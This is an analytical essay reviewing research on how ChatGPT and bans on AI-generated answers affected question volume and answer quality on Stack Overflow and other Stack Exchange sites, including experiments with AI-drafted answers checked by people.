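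The results for votes on questions are weaker and less consistent. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a slight, short-lived rise in the share of questions with positive scores and no change in the share with negative ones. Helic and Santos found no consistent effect on question scores.

*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) describes an earlier study comparing questions about Python with questions about R, a language for statistics. Relative to R, Python had fewer questions after ChatGPT appeared and a higher average question score, but a smaller share of askers' problems was resolved. The earlier study interpreted the lower share as a sign that the questions were more complex, but it could equally mean that fewer people were answering or that their answers were worse.

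### What researchers measured in the answers

Four of the studies looked at answers, including those by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues and by Helic and Santos. *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution* (Shan and Qiu, 2025) covers answerers who used AI tools, and *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* compares people who mostly asked with people who mostly answered.

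| Measure | Study | Compared with | Result for answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Similar Stack Exchange sites | No significant change |
| Votes | Helic and Santos | Same months a year earlier | No consistent effect |
| Length | Helic and Santos | Same months a year earlier | Longer |
| Length | Shan and Qiu | Answerers who didn't use AI tools | Shorter |
| Readability | Shan and Qiu | Answerers who didn't use AI tools | Easier to read |
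| Acceptance | *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* | Each group's own earlier trend | Lower for habitual askers, higher for habitual answerers |
| Correctness | None | | |

The evidence on answers also stops early. The data used by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues and by Helic and Santos end in May 2023, and the acceptance figures end that November. By then people had been using ChatGPT for a year at most, and Stack Overflow was still getting far more questions than it does now.

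### Why steady votes don't settle it

To compare old and new answers fairly, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted only the votes each answer received in its first five weeks. They called an answer good if its score was above zero, bad if below, and neutral if exactly zero. The shares of good, bad and neutral answers followed the same trends after ChatGPT's release as before it.

Helic and Santos found that average answer scores fell by about 40% over the two years they studied, but the fall began before ChatGPT and didn't speed up afterwards. Their data run to March 2024. If they used the scores as of that date, some of the fall would come from the difference in voting time, because answers from June 2021 had almost three years to collect votes and answers from May 2023 had ten months.

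Both results are evidence against a large change in what voters thought of the answers. They don't show whether the answers were correct, because a polished wrong answer can get nearly as many votes as a right one.

Suppose readers give a correct answer one upvote on average, a clumsy wrong answer 0.2 and a polished wrong answer 0.8. A site gets 1,000 new answers a month, of which 750 are correct and 250 are clumsy and wrong, so the average answer gets 0.8 upvotes. A year later, 700 of the 1,000 are correct, 150 are clumsy and wrong, and 150 are polished and wrong. The share of correct answers has fallen by five percentage points, but the average has risen to 0.85 upvotes.

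Voters may also judge an answer against the others on the page. If every answer got a little worse, the best of them could still get as many votes as before. Moderators were also deleting model-written answers during these months, so the vote counts may leave out some of the worst ones.

By one detector's estimate, models wrote only 3.6% of answers in early 2023. Even if those answers got no upvotes, and human-written ones in their place would have got the average number, the site's average would have dropped by less than 4%. A fall that small could easily be hidden by ordinary week-to-week variation.

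By the same reasoning, steady votes are compatible with better answers. Readers who can't spot a hidden error may not notice its absence either.

### Longer answers from the site, shorter ones from AI users

Before ChatGPT's release, the average answer in Helic and Santos's data was steady at about 20.5 lines. Six months after the release, it was about 22 lines, or 7% longer. Questions grew more, from about 39 lines to 43.5, and contained longer code examples.

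One would expect longer questions to get longer answers. If an asker posts 60 lines of code instead of 20, a good reply may need to quote and correct more of it, so it may be longer than an answer from 2021 without being more likely to work.

Answers can also be longer because of padding, such as the alternative fixes that engineers found in many model-written answers to hardware questions. We can't tell from the average whether the extra line and a half reflects more explanation, harder problems or more padding.

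By contrast, Shan and Qiu found that people who used AI tools posted almost 17% more answers a day than people who didn't, and that their answers were about 23% shorter, according to the University of Florida's *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities*. Together, these figures imply that AI users wrote about 10% less text in total.

Both findings can be true if only a minority of answerers used AI tools, because everyone else's longer replies to harder questions could still raise the site's average answer length. AI users wrote less per answer, which is surprising because chatbots tend to be wordy. They may have cut the text down or asked for something short. Shan and Qiu think these users learned from the chatbot how to write more digestible answers. AI increased the number of answers less among people who used it heavily, which the researchers attribute to the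 mental effort of dealing with its output.

The university suggests that sites allow moderate AI use instead of banning it, but the study measured quality by length and readability. An answer that is 23% shorter takes less time to read, but if it is wrong, it wastes just as much debugging time. The study therefore can't show whether the extra answers helped anyone, which is what a site would most want to know before changing its rules.

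### Acceptance fell in one group and rose in another

The most suggestive evidence that answers got worse comes from data on accepted answers. *Navigating the Changing Landscape* covers November 2021 to November 2023 and studies two groups of users who had at least ten posts in the year before ChatGPT: habitual askers, whose posts were at least 80% questions, and habitual answerers, whose posts were at least 80% answers. The researchers extended each group's earlier trend and compared it with what happened after ChatGPT appeared.

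After ChatGPT's release, the acceptance rate for habitual askers' answers dropped by about two percentage points and then kept declining. Their answers also became slightly more similar to GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, while the similarity of habitual answerers' posts hardly changed.

This fits the idea that people who seldom answered had begun pasting wrong answers from a chatbot. The researchers also tested whether these users had moved to harder or abandoned questions, or faced more competing answers, but neither seemed to explain the drop. They think it may have happened because the answers were inaccurate, or because askers increasingly preferred established answerers.

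The paper also says that habitual askers produced more answers after ChatGPT. The average per person did rise, but the paper's figures suggest that the group's total fell. About 7,300 of them posted answers before the release and about 3,400 afterwards. Those who answered in both periods averaged almost the same number as before, while many who had written only one or two answers stopped. If the published averages cover each whole year, the group's total fell by about 43%. This group is therefore unlikely to have posted a large number of pasted answers, though some members may well have pasted some.

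By contrast, the acceptance rate of habitual answerers rose by about two percentage points when ChatGPT was released, then drifted down slightly. They also write far more answers each, so the site's overall rate may not have fallen.

The rise in acceptance rates may not mean that answers improved. An asker can accept only one answer, so the rate also rises when fewer answers compete, even if they are no better than before. Less successful answerers may also have left, which would raise the group's rate without anyone improving.

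### What it would take to measure correctness

Someone has to grade correctness by hand, which is probably why these researchers didn't measure it. But it could be done. A study with about 1,250 graded answers from each period would have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share of correct answers from 75% to 70%. Grading all 2,500 would take roughly 1,000 hours at the Purdue researchers' pace of 25 minutes an answer.

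Graders shouldn't know when each answer was posted, and they would have to test it with the software people used at the time. Otherwise they would mark down older answers for being obsolete. They would also need the deleted answers, which are missing from the public data.

Detecting a fall from 75% to 74% correct answers would take about 30,000 answers from each period. Model-written answers alone might have caused a fall of roughly that size in early 2023, assuming that they made up 3.6% of all answers, that 48% of them were correct, as under the Purdue study's strict standard, and that 75% of human answers were correct. The fall could be larger on a site with a larger share of model-written answers.

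The shift to harder questions could have a much bigger effect. Suppose that 90% of answers to basic questions, 75% of answers to intermediate questions and 60% of answers to advanced questions are correct throughout. With Han and colleagues' figures for the mix of Python questions, the overall share of correct answers would fall from about 78% to about 68% over three years. The three percentages are invented, but a researcher who blamed a ten-point fall on pasted AI answers could easily be wrong about nearly all of it.

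### Which effect can these studies identify?

Comparing Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT's release measures the combined effect of all the changes the release caused. Easy questions moved to chatbots, some people pasted in chatbot answers, some good answerers may have posted less, and others may have used a chatbot to check their work. Stack Overflow also banned ChatGPT answers only five days after the release, so weekly data can't separate the ban's effect from the release's.

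These studies can link the loss of questions to chatbots fairly well. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts fell more in programming languages with more public code on GitHub, and Han and colleagues found that questions fell more in languages that already had more questions on Stack Overflow. Within Python, the shift away from basic questions was clearest on popular topics. Chatbots had the most material to learn from in these areas, so we would expect this pattern if people were asking chatbots instead. A general loss of interest in the site would explain it less well.

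These studies don't isolate the effect of model-written answers, because none of the researchers could observe directly which answers a model had written. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say they don't address the issue. Han and colleagues treat posts from after the release as human-written because of the ban, but concede that enforcement was imperfect. Using comparison sites doesn't solve the problem, because people can paste a chatbot's answer on a mathematics site as easily as on Stack Overflow. If they did, subtracting one site's change from the other's would cancel out part of the effect.

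*Navigating the Changing Landscape* comes closest to showing that AI-written answers lowered quality, because it found that the same group of people gave more chatbot-like answers and had their answers accepted less often. But it doesn't show that the chatbot-like answers were the ones askers didn't accept, and its researchers warn that they measured changes around ChatGPT's release, not the effect of using AI.

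Researchers could avoid the problem of a changing mix of questions by studying only questions posted before ChatGPT's release, since it can't have changed how difficult those were. They could grade answers that arrived a year or more after the question, and compare those written before November 2022 with those written afterwards. If the later answers were wrong more often on equally old and equally difficult questions, the loss of easy questions couldn't be the reason. The researchers would still have to work out whether chatbots had written the bad answers or the people who used to write good ones had left.

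## Did banning model-written answers improve the rest?

ChatGPT's release changed both where people asked questions and how they wrote answers. A ban changes only what people may post on one site, and askers can still take their easy questions to a chatbot. So if answers change on sites with bans but not on similar sites without them, the loss of easy questions is a less likely explanation. Ma, He and colleagues, who studied bans across Stack Exchange, warn for the same reason against treating a ban as the reverse of ChatGPT's release.

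A ban can also raise the average quality of a site's answers just by removing below-average ones. To find out whether it improved the rest, you have to know what the people who wrote the other answers did after the ban.

### Stack Overflow against a forum on Reddit

Sameer Borwankar of McGill University and three colleagues studied Stack Overflow's ban in *Unraveling the Impact*. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Stack Overflow's posts after the ban with the change over the same period on AskProgramming, a Reddit forum that the ban didn't cover.

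After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow were longer, used more complex language and had a more positive tone than the comparison with Reddit would predict. They also got more upvotes. The questions didn't change discernibly in these respects. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and a supplementary analysis suggests that fewer people contributed for the first time.

Borwankar and colleagues take the extra upvotes as a sign that users thought the answers were better. They may be right, but votes per answer can also rise when unpopular answers are deleted or when fewer answers share the votes. For example, 1,000 upvotes on 1,000 answers average one each, while the same number on 800 answers average 1.25. Length also affects votes, since voters tend to favour the longest answer on a page.

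Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with other question-and-answer sites over much the same months and found no significant change in the votes on its answers. Both results can be true, because a difference-in-differences estimate is positive if votes rose on Stack Overflow or fell on Reddit.

The timing is a bigger problem. Stack Overflow announced its ban five days after ChatGPT's release, so a comparison with Reddit isolates the ban's effect only if the release affected both sites equally. It probably didn't, because Burtch and colleagues found that Stack Overflow lost questions after the release while Reddit's programming communities held steady. Much of the fall in posts that Borwankar and colleagues link to the ban could therefore be due to people leaving for ChatGPT, who might have left just as fast without a ban.

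The longer answers could have the same cause, if the remaining questions were harder and needed more explanation. The questions showed no discernible change, which counts against this. But Helic and Santos found that questions on Stack Overflow got longer after ChatGPT's release, so the evidence conflicts.

Part of the drop in first-time contributors is easier to connect to the ban. Under Stack Overflow's policy, coping with the volume of pasted answers "means dealing with users, rather than individual posts". When moderators suspend a newcomer for pasting, the site also loses anything that person would have written unaided. Other newcomers may have decided not to post rather than risk an accusation. But newcomers also had the simplest questions, and so the most reason to try a chatbot instead.

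Reddit communities set their own rules, and the moderators in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* said they restricted AI-generated content because they feared for quality, so Reddit isn't a clean example of a site without restrictions either. If AskProgramming's regulars also discouraged pasted AI answers, the comparison would understate the effect of Stack Overflow's ban.

### Italy's block and an imagined ban

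The first of Borwankar and colleagues' two further tests used Italy's nationwide block on ChatGPT, which lasted about four weeks in spring 2023. They report that the results support their findings. The test also helps with the timing problem, because the block began four months after ChatGPT's release.

Stack Overflow's rule left people free to use ChatGPT for anything except their posts, but Italy's ban took the chatbot away from both askers and answerers. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2024) studied Italy's ban as the loss of a work tool, comparing the daily coding output of over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Programmers who lost ChatGPT at work might have asked more questions on a forum or had less time to answer other people's, and a rule about posting would have neither effect. The Italian ban is therefore better evidence of how people behave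 without a chatbot than of what a site gains by banning pasted text.

The second test was an experiment in which 440 people responded to an imagined scenario. According to the researchers, it gave direct evidence that when a site restricts AI-generated content, contributors engage in "compensatory knowledge signaling", meaning that they work harder to show they know the subject. The phrase comes from consumer research by Packard and Wooten (2013) on people who talk more about products when they feel they know less than they should.

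This plausibly explains why the answers grew longer and more complex, and it doesn't depend on what else happened in December 2022. But people may act differently on a real site than in an imagined scenario. The explanation also makes the main result look less like an improvement. If people add words to prove their expertise, the asker may not need those words, and someone who is wrong can add them just as easily.

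### Fifteen sites with bans

Other Stack Exchange sites announced bans at various dates over the following months, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a ban from that of ChatGPT's release. Ma and colleagues found 18 communities that had a ban by April 2023. They matched 15 of these to 85 communities without a ban, using measures such as age, questions per day, number of answers deleted and whether the site dealt with science and technology. They compared the two groups week by week from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023.

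After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% on average, while the number of answers per question didn't change. The share of questions that had an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points from an average of about 16%, a drop of roughly one fifth.

These were mostly small sites. A typical one got about 15 questions a week, by the paper's averages, so the changes amount to two more questions a week and one fewer quick solution every two weeks. The data can't include Stack Overflow, which got some 25,000 questions a week at the time, because no site in the data got more than about 525 in a week.

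Ma and colleagues found the effects only outside science and technology, on sites about subjects such as culture, the arts and professional life. They then repeated the analysis with a newer method, by the econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna, that compares each site only with sites that don't have a ban yet. Ordinary difference-in-differences can mislead when sites adopt a rule at different times, partly because it also compares sites with later bans to sites that already have one.

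| Sites | Method | Change in questions | Change in share with an accepted answer within eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Ordinary | +13% | −3.3 points |
| All | Newer | +7%, not significant | −2.3 points, not significant |
| Science and technology | Ordinary | +6%, not significant | −0.7 points, not significant |
| Science and technology | Newer | 0%, not significant | +3.8 points, not significant |
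| Other subjects | Ordinary | +22% | −6.7 points |
| Other subjects | Newer | +17% | −11.4 points |

With the newer method, the effect across all sites could be due to chance, though two other methods designed for the same problem agreed with the ordinary one. The effect outside science and technology holds up under both the newer and ordinary methods, but it comes from only some of the 15 sites with bans, so one or two unusual sites could strongly affect it.

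The sites also chose for themselves whether to ban, and matching can't fully correct for that. A community that debates ChatGPT and settles on a rule probably has committed regulars, and it might have done better than others even without a ban. Ma and colleagues checked whether the two groups were moving in parallel before the bans. They were in the last eight weeks, but in some earlier weeks the number of questions differed significantly. The typical site had only about five weeks of data before its ban, including ChatGPT's first weeks and usually Christmas, so there wasn't much of a trend to check.

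### Why would a ban bring more questions and slower solutions?

Ma and colleagues had ChatGPT answer up to ten questions from each site, 1,612 in all, and two annotators rated its replies against the accepted answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 3.4. After a ban, questions rose by 22% on sites where the ratings were below the median, but did not rise significantly on the others. The researchers think a ban shows askers that people write the answers on a site, which attracts those who want that. This would explain the increase on the sites with lower ratings.

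They offer a similar explanation involving social contact, since questions rose significantly on sites where the wording of questions was more about people and relationships, but not significantly on the others. This explanation is weak, because the estimated rise was 11% on the more social sites and 14% on the less social ones. The 14% rise was not statistically significant only because the estimate was less precise, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

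I also expect that most askers never read a site's announcements, so it isn't obvious how they would learn of a ban. The researchers found the changes only in communities that had already been discussing AI-generated content a lot, which somewhat supports their case.

Solutions slowed on a different set of sites, those where ChatGPT's replies had good ratings. After a ban, the share of questions with a quick accepted answer fell by 5.1 percentage points on these sites and hardly changed where the ratings were poor. You would expect this if some people had been using ChatGPT to write decent answers quickly and then stopped.

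But the loss of pasted answers is probably too small to explain the whole drop. The sites got roughly 97 answers per 100 questions, and the detector Ma and colleagues used flagged 3.6% of answers as model-written, or three or four per 100 questions. Askers would have had to accept nearly all of these within eight hours for their removal to cut quick solutions by 3.3 per 100 questions. If askers accepted them about as often as other answers, removing them would cut quick solutions by only about 0.6 per 100 questions. The detector may have missed many model-written answers, though, and people may have used ChatGPT for drafts that the detector couldn't recognise.

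The extra questions could account for some of the rest. If 100 questions become 113 and none of the 13 new ones gets a quick solution, the share solved quickly falls from 16.3% to 14.4%, even though the other askers do as well as before. But this explanation fits poorly with the split by ratings, because the sites with significantly more questions weren't the ones that slowed down.

Ma and colleagues also suggest that people put in more effort. Outside science and technology, questions and answers became longer and more subjective after a ban, and used more words about people. More experienced users were asking and answering. This is the closest the study comes to showing that a ban improved the remaining answers, and careful answers to complicated questions take longer to write.

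The fall in quick acceptance is hard to judge. An asker who gets a good answer after ten hours counts against the ban, and so does one who would have accepted a plausible wrong answer after ten minutes but never saw it because of the ban. The researchers got similar results with other time limits, but changing the limit can't separate these two cases from that of an asker who simply waited longer for the same help.

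### Did worse human answers fill the gap?

Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, reached a more negative conclusion about the same network. They used a generalized synthetic control, which uses data from sites without a ban to estimate what would have happened to a site with a ban if it hadn't adopted one, giving more weight to patterns that matched that site before its ban. They found fewer questions and answers after the bans, lower quality in both, and fewer resolved questions.

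They argue that human answers of even lower average quality partly replaced the model-written ones. They reason that deleting below-average answers should raise the average, so if it falls, something else must have got worse. Suppose a site has 90 human answers averaging 2 upvotes and ten model-written ones averaging 1.5, for an overall average of 1.95. A ban removes the ten, people write six new answers, and the average drops to 1.9. If the original 90 still average 2, the six new ones must average 0.4.

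Wang and Zheng's explanation is possible, since some people who can't paste a model's answer will post a guess, but a lower average alone isn't enough to tell whose answers were worse. The average would also fall if some of the best answerers had left or if the regulars had become less careful. On Stack Overflow, experienced users were cutting back on answers in these months for reasons that may have had nothing to do with the ban.

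They also argue that the damage spread to questions, because fewer and worse answers gave people less reason to ask, especially people with good questions.

### Why the studies disagree about questions

| | Borwankar and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Wang and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with bans | Stack Overflow | 15 smaller sites | Stack Exchange sites, dominated by Stack Overflow |
| Compared with | A Reddit forum | 85 matched sites | Estimates from sites without bans |
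| Questions | Fewer | More, outside science and technology | Fewer and worse |
| Answers | Fewer, with more upvotes | No change per question | Fewer and worse |

The studies most likely disagree because of Stack Overflow. Ma and colleagues describe Wang and Zheng's sample as dominated by it, and it was losing questions to ChatGPT faster than most sites. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute that loss to ChatGPT's release, while the ban studies attribute a decline there that began the same week to the ban. The release and the ban can't each explain the whole decline. The release seems the better explanation for most of it, since a chatbot that answers programming questions in seconds gives people a much stronger reason to stop asking on the site than a ban on AI-written answers does.

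The result also depends on how researchers weight the sites. Suppose 14 small sites each go from 15 questions a week to 17, while one large site goes from 25,000 to 23,000. The average percentage change per site is positive, but the network loses nearly 2,000 questions a week.

The disagreement about technical sites may not be real. For science and technology, Ma and colleagues' ordinary estimate is a 6% rise in questions, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 24%. With the newer method, a fall of nearly 18% is possible. So their data don't rule out that bans reduced the number of questions on technical sites by a fair amount.

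Outside those subjects, the conflict is harder to explain. Wang and Zheng's explanation depends on answers declining before questions do, but Ma and colleagues found no drop in answers per question. This sequence apparently didn't start on small sites about culture or the arts.

### Rules that people kept breaking

All these studies measure the effect of announcing a ban, not the effect of having no model-written answers. On the sites that Ma and colleagues studied, bans reduced model-written answers but didn't end them. If a ban stops only half of these answers, a comparison between sites will show roughly half the direct effect of stopping them all.

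Detected AI-written answers rose slightly on sites without bans. This may only be because more people were trying ChatGPT, but some people may have started pasting its answers there after other sites banned them. In that case, the bans made the comparison sites worse, and the comparison overstates how much the bans helped.

Later enforcement is hard to see in public data. Liu compared the September 2023 and April 2024 copies of the Stack Exchange archive, excluding Stack Overflow, and found that only 4,663 of 3.55 million answers had disappeared, 1,867 of them written after ChatGPT's release. On code-heavy sites, words typical of language models were nearly twice as frequent in the deleted answers as in those that stayed, so people were probably removing some model-written answers, though not many. The comparison misses answers deleted before September 2023, when most of the bans were new.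 Liu also had no record of which sites had a rule, so we can't tell from the rise in such words across the network whether the rules worked.

The summer of 2023, when the company's instruction to moderators was in force, might offer a better test. The instruction took away most of the power to enforce existing bans, but changed much less on sites without them. If bans improve answers, quality should have fallen on the sites with bans and recovered in the autumn. The moderators' strike that summer would complicate the comparison, but researchers could at least check whether quality also fell on striking sites without bans.

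### Would a ban do the same now?

These studies covered chatbots from 2022 and early 2023. Ma and colleagues suspect that bans made no difference to technical sites partly because ChatGPT was then too poor at careful reasoning to help answerers there much, and they expect that gap to shrink. If bans slow a site down mainly where chatbots are good, as their ratings suggest, a programming site with a ban would probably lose more quick solutions in 2026 than it did then. The ban would also block fewer wrong answers for every right one it blocked.

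They propose a mixed policy, in which a site would mark simple, impersonal questions as open to AI-generated answers and reserve complicated or personal ones for people. This would avoid a single rule for every question, but someone would have to sort them, and a question that looks simple may not be.

Upvotes, length and quick acceptance aren't enough to determine whether bans made the remaining answers more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to grade human answers from before and after the bans, on sites that imposed them and sites that didn't. Comparing the changes on the two sets of sites takes more data than a simple before-and-after comparison. To have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point improvement from about 75% correct, they would need around 2,500 answers in each of the four groups, or 10,000 in total. Grading them at the Purdue researchers' pace would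 take more than 4,000 hours.

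## Can model-written answers help if people check them first?

If people checked each model-written answer before it was published, a site could keep the correct ones instead of banning them all. Stack Exchange tried this in 2025, and some sites have looked for easier ways to get part of the benefit.

### The case for letting them in

Model-written answers that people check first are easiest to justify for questions that nobody has answered. A pasted answer to a new question competes with whatever an expert was about to write, but if the question has waited four years, probably no expert is about to answer it. In the comments collected in *Timeline for What is "Answer Bot" and what is it doing?*, one user thought it was a waste for people to write what AI could already draft decently.

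There is also a good case for letting people who write in a second language use a chatbot to tidy their English. Stack Overflow's ban covers rewording, so a programmer who has fixed a bug but writes poor English has to post rough text or nothing. If rewording were allowed, the site would gain a solution that a person had already tested.

Finally, the first bans addressed much weaker models. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin (2026), in *Care for a little more AI?*, writes that frontier models are far better than he is at many mathematical tasks. They have an encyclopedic knowledge of his field, while he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. (He also questions whether mathematicians should welcome the rapid spread of AI-generated proofs, so he isn't asking for more of them.)

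### Answer Assistant

In September 2024, Stack Exchange offered moderators $20 each to learn about a plan for AI-generated answers and give feedback on it. In early December, a user noticed an account called "Answer Bot" on the Web Applications site. The account was part of an early test that the company had meant only moderators to see. Web Applications soon dropped out of the test, and the Raspberry Pi, User Experience, and Arts and Crafts sites replaced it.

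Stack Overflow's *Answer Assistant* describes how the experiment worked:

1. A language model drafted an answer to a question that met the site's criteria. According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, these could include the question's age and whether it already had answers.
2. Moderators and users with enough reputation could see the draft, which carried a warning that it might be incorrect. They could edit it and vote on it. DevClass gives the threshold as 50 points, roughly what five upvotes on answers would earn.
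3. If enough users verified the draft and its score was above zero, the site published it under the name Answer Bot.
4. Anyone could then read it.

According to its profile, the Answer Bot account owned the answers so that nobody got "unnecessary reputation" from them. This removed one motive for pasting in model-written answers, but the site still needed people to check them. One user asked the company not to award points for reviews, because some reviewers would approve drafts without reading them. But without points, people have little reason to review a bot's answers unless they enjoy it.

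People who tried reviewing model-written drafts disagreed about how useful they were. A Web Applications moderator, initially optimistic, found them too long, repetitive and poor. Reviewing and editing them took substantial effort even in subjects the moderator knew well, and the moderator expected experts to lose interest in answering. Staff agreed that the drafts were too wordy and said they had changed the prompt after feedback from the test sites. Another participant in the early trial was confident that the drafts were reasonable more than half the time, and thought that reviewing an answer generally took less time than writing one. They could both be right, because even if most drafts are reasonable, reviewers still have to find the ones that aren't.

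Stack Overflow doesn't seem to have published any results from the Answer Assistant experiment. Its *Community Products roadmap update, April 2025* (2025) reviews work from January to March and reports a 12% improvement in question success rates from a different tool, Question Assistant, but doesn't mention Answer Assistant. Neither does its *Community Products roadmap update, July 2025* (2025), which reviews the next quarter. A later version of Stack Overflow's description of the experiment uses the past tense but doesn't give the number of approved drafts or a reason for ending it.

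The best clue to the reason is Philippe's reply to the Web Applications moderator in February 2025. He thought the experiment would very likely end rather than become a permanent feature, at least without a massive overhaul. He called this an informed guess, and the company may have had other reasons too.

### When is checking cheaper than writing?

Suppose a model drafts 100 answers, and the site publishes a draft only if all its reviewers approve it. Each review takes ten minutes. Each reviewer approves 90% of the correct drafts and 40% of the wrong ones, about the share of wrong answers that the 12 programmers in the Purdue study missed.

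| Drafts that are correct | Reviewers per draft | Published answers that are correct | Reviewing time per correct answer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 69% | 22 minutes |
| 50% | 2 | 84% | 49 minutes |
| 50% | 3 | 92% | 82 minutes |
| 90% | 1 | 95% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 2 | 98% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 3 | 99% | 46 minutes |

If half the drafts are wrong, two reviewers can bring the published answers up to a decent standard, but they spend 49 minutes per correct answer. An expert who could write and test an answer in 20 minutes would be faster without the draft. If 90% of the drafts are correct, a single reviewer gets better results in 12 minutes per correct answer. So checking drafts could have been not worthwhile in early 2025 but still be worth trying with the models of late 2026. One user suggested repeating the experiment in a couple of years.

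The table is too optimistic if reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when they all read the same confident text. It also weights everyone's time equally. Some users objected that anyone able to verify an answer could write one without the bot. Another replied that checking a solution is easier than finding one. That is often true of code, since you can run a script that you couldn't have written. It is much less true of an explanation of why something happens, because a reviewer may need to know nearly as much as the author.

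Often nobody on the site knows the answer to an old unanswered question, so nobody there can check the draft either. As *UQ* showed, most of the drafts may well be wrong.

The published description doesn't cover what would happen if a wrong draft passed review. In December 2024, users asked whether they could downvote or flag the bot's public answers, and whether it would respond to objections. If the ordinary rules applied, a wrong answer would have been about as hard to delete as anyone else's, and it would have had no human author to correct it.

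### Help with the English but not the mathematics

MathOverflow, a site for research-level mathematics, lets people use AI for the language of an answer but not for its mathematical content. Under the October 2025 wording of its rule, posters should say when they have used a tool for editing or translation. If the mathematics seems AI-generated, the site will probably delete the post and take back any reputation it earned.

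The poster does most of the checking here, which takes little effort because the rule asks people to post only mathematics they could have produced themselves. They still have to check the wording, since a translation that turns "at most" into "at least" can make a correct proof wrong, and someone who needed the translation may not notice. Server Fault's policy warns that editing tools can introduce information that wasn't in the original.

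Moderators have a harder job once a site allows AI to polish the text, because machine-like prose is no longer evidence that anyone broke the rule. They have to judge where the argument came from. They could ask the poster to explain a step, but the poster can paste that question into a chatbot too.

One of the rule's reasons, that AI can't consistently answer typical MathOverflow questions, looks outdated given Duminil-Copin's experience less than a year later. The site also argues that askers probably have access to the same tools and want feedback from an actual expert, and better models don't weaken that argument.

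But experts now use these tools for the mathematics as well. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct, but their objections often save him time. Posting such an argument would seem to break MathOverflow's rule, even though a professional mathematician had checked it. Excluding these arguments is a loss for the site, and the loss will grow if more mathematicians work this way.

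Another option is to put AI-generated mathematics on a separate site. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) presents a public site where mathematicians can examine, correct and eventually validate such work. Readers there know that an argument may be unchecked, and a bad one doesn't push a human answer down the page. But the site still needs mathematicians willing to do the checking, and they are already short of time elsewhere.

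### Labels without a required check

Disclosure rules leave most of the checking to readers. In November 2025, Server Fault's policy allowed generated text if the poster labeled it, which takes only a sentence or two. The policy advised people to use parts of a chatbot's reply to support their own answer rather than paste the whole reply. Posting a lot of generated text in a short time can break the network's code of conduct, even if all of it is labeled.

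A label shows where the text came from, but not whether anyone tested it. Users of Web Applications had agreed that a person must also verify AI-generated answers. A site could also ask posters how they checked an answer, such as which version of the software they tried it on. Some people would lie, but the honest ones would save readers some work.

A wrong answer is easier to delete if it is unlabelled, because it then breaks the rule requiring labels.

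### AI Assist

In December 2025, Stack Overflow added a chatbot called AI Assist to its main site while keeping its ban on AI-generated posts. Stack Overflow says the tool searches the network's existing answers, shows the best matches with credit to their authors, and then has a language model check them for completeness and alternatives and add to them if necessary. According to Stack Exchange, the layout shows which parts come from people and which from the model. Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* presents searching existing answers first as the core of the design.

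The generated text goes to the asker and doesn't become an answer on the site, so volunteers have nothing new to review. Voters have had a chance to judge the human-written part, but only the asker checks the model's part. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model answers alone, so people with the most unusual questions get the answers that other people have checked least.

A mistake in AI Assist also does less lasting damage than one in a posted answer, because no public answer remains for later visitors to find, although people can save and share their chats. But if an expert notices and corrects the mistake in a shared chat, the next person to ask may still get the same mistake, whereas a comment or edit on a posted answer can help everyone who reads it later.

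Stack Overflow said more than 285,000 people had visited AI Assist by the time it launched. A staff member replying to comments on the company's announcement said over 80% of the questions were technical. These figures reflect people's interest in trying the tool but don't measure whether its answers were right. Many of the comments were hostile, and one person asked why human experts should keep spending their time on the site.

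Another user saw a contradiction with the ban, since one of its stated reasons is that people who want an AI answer can get it elsewhere. The reply was that the policy keeps generated text separate from human answers but doesn't bar it from the site. That is a fair reading, but the separation may get harder to maintain because Stack Overflow plans to put AI Assist on individual question pages, where generated text would appear close to the answers people wrote.

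### Why not just ask a chatbot?

Askers can get a chatbot's answer themselves, which is the obvious objection to all these arrangements except help with language. Most programmers already get answers this way. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. An asker's own chatbot may also be able to see the rest of their program and answer follow-up questions, so a pasted reply to the posted question could well be worse than the answer they already have.

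A checked answer is worth more than an unchecked one, and the check can save more time than it takes. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a wrong answer wastes an hour of each reader's time. Unchecked answers then waste an average of six minutes per reader. If a volunteer spends half an hour on a check that catches any mistake, the check makes up for that time once five people have read the answer. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, it takes 50 readers. But if a mistake would delete a database and waste 100 hours, even the 99% chatbot's answer is worth checking for a single reader.

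People seem to want this kind of check. Stack Overflow said, in a statement reprinted by Slashdot, that developers report visiting the site to verify AI-generated answers. The company has also launched a test version of a service where AI agents share and verify solutions. If it works, checking could take much less effort, though agents built on similar models may miss the same errors.

If people upvote a model-written draft because it looks right, without checking it, they add almost nothing to what the asker could get from a model alone. Volunteers' time is also best spent on questions that many people read or where mistakes have serious consequences, but the criteria DevClass mentions for Answer Assistant were a question's age and whether anyone had answered it.
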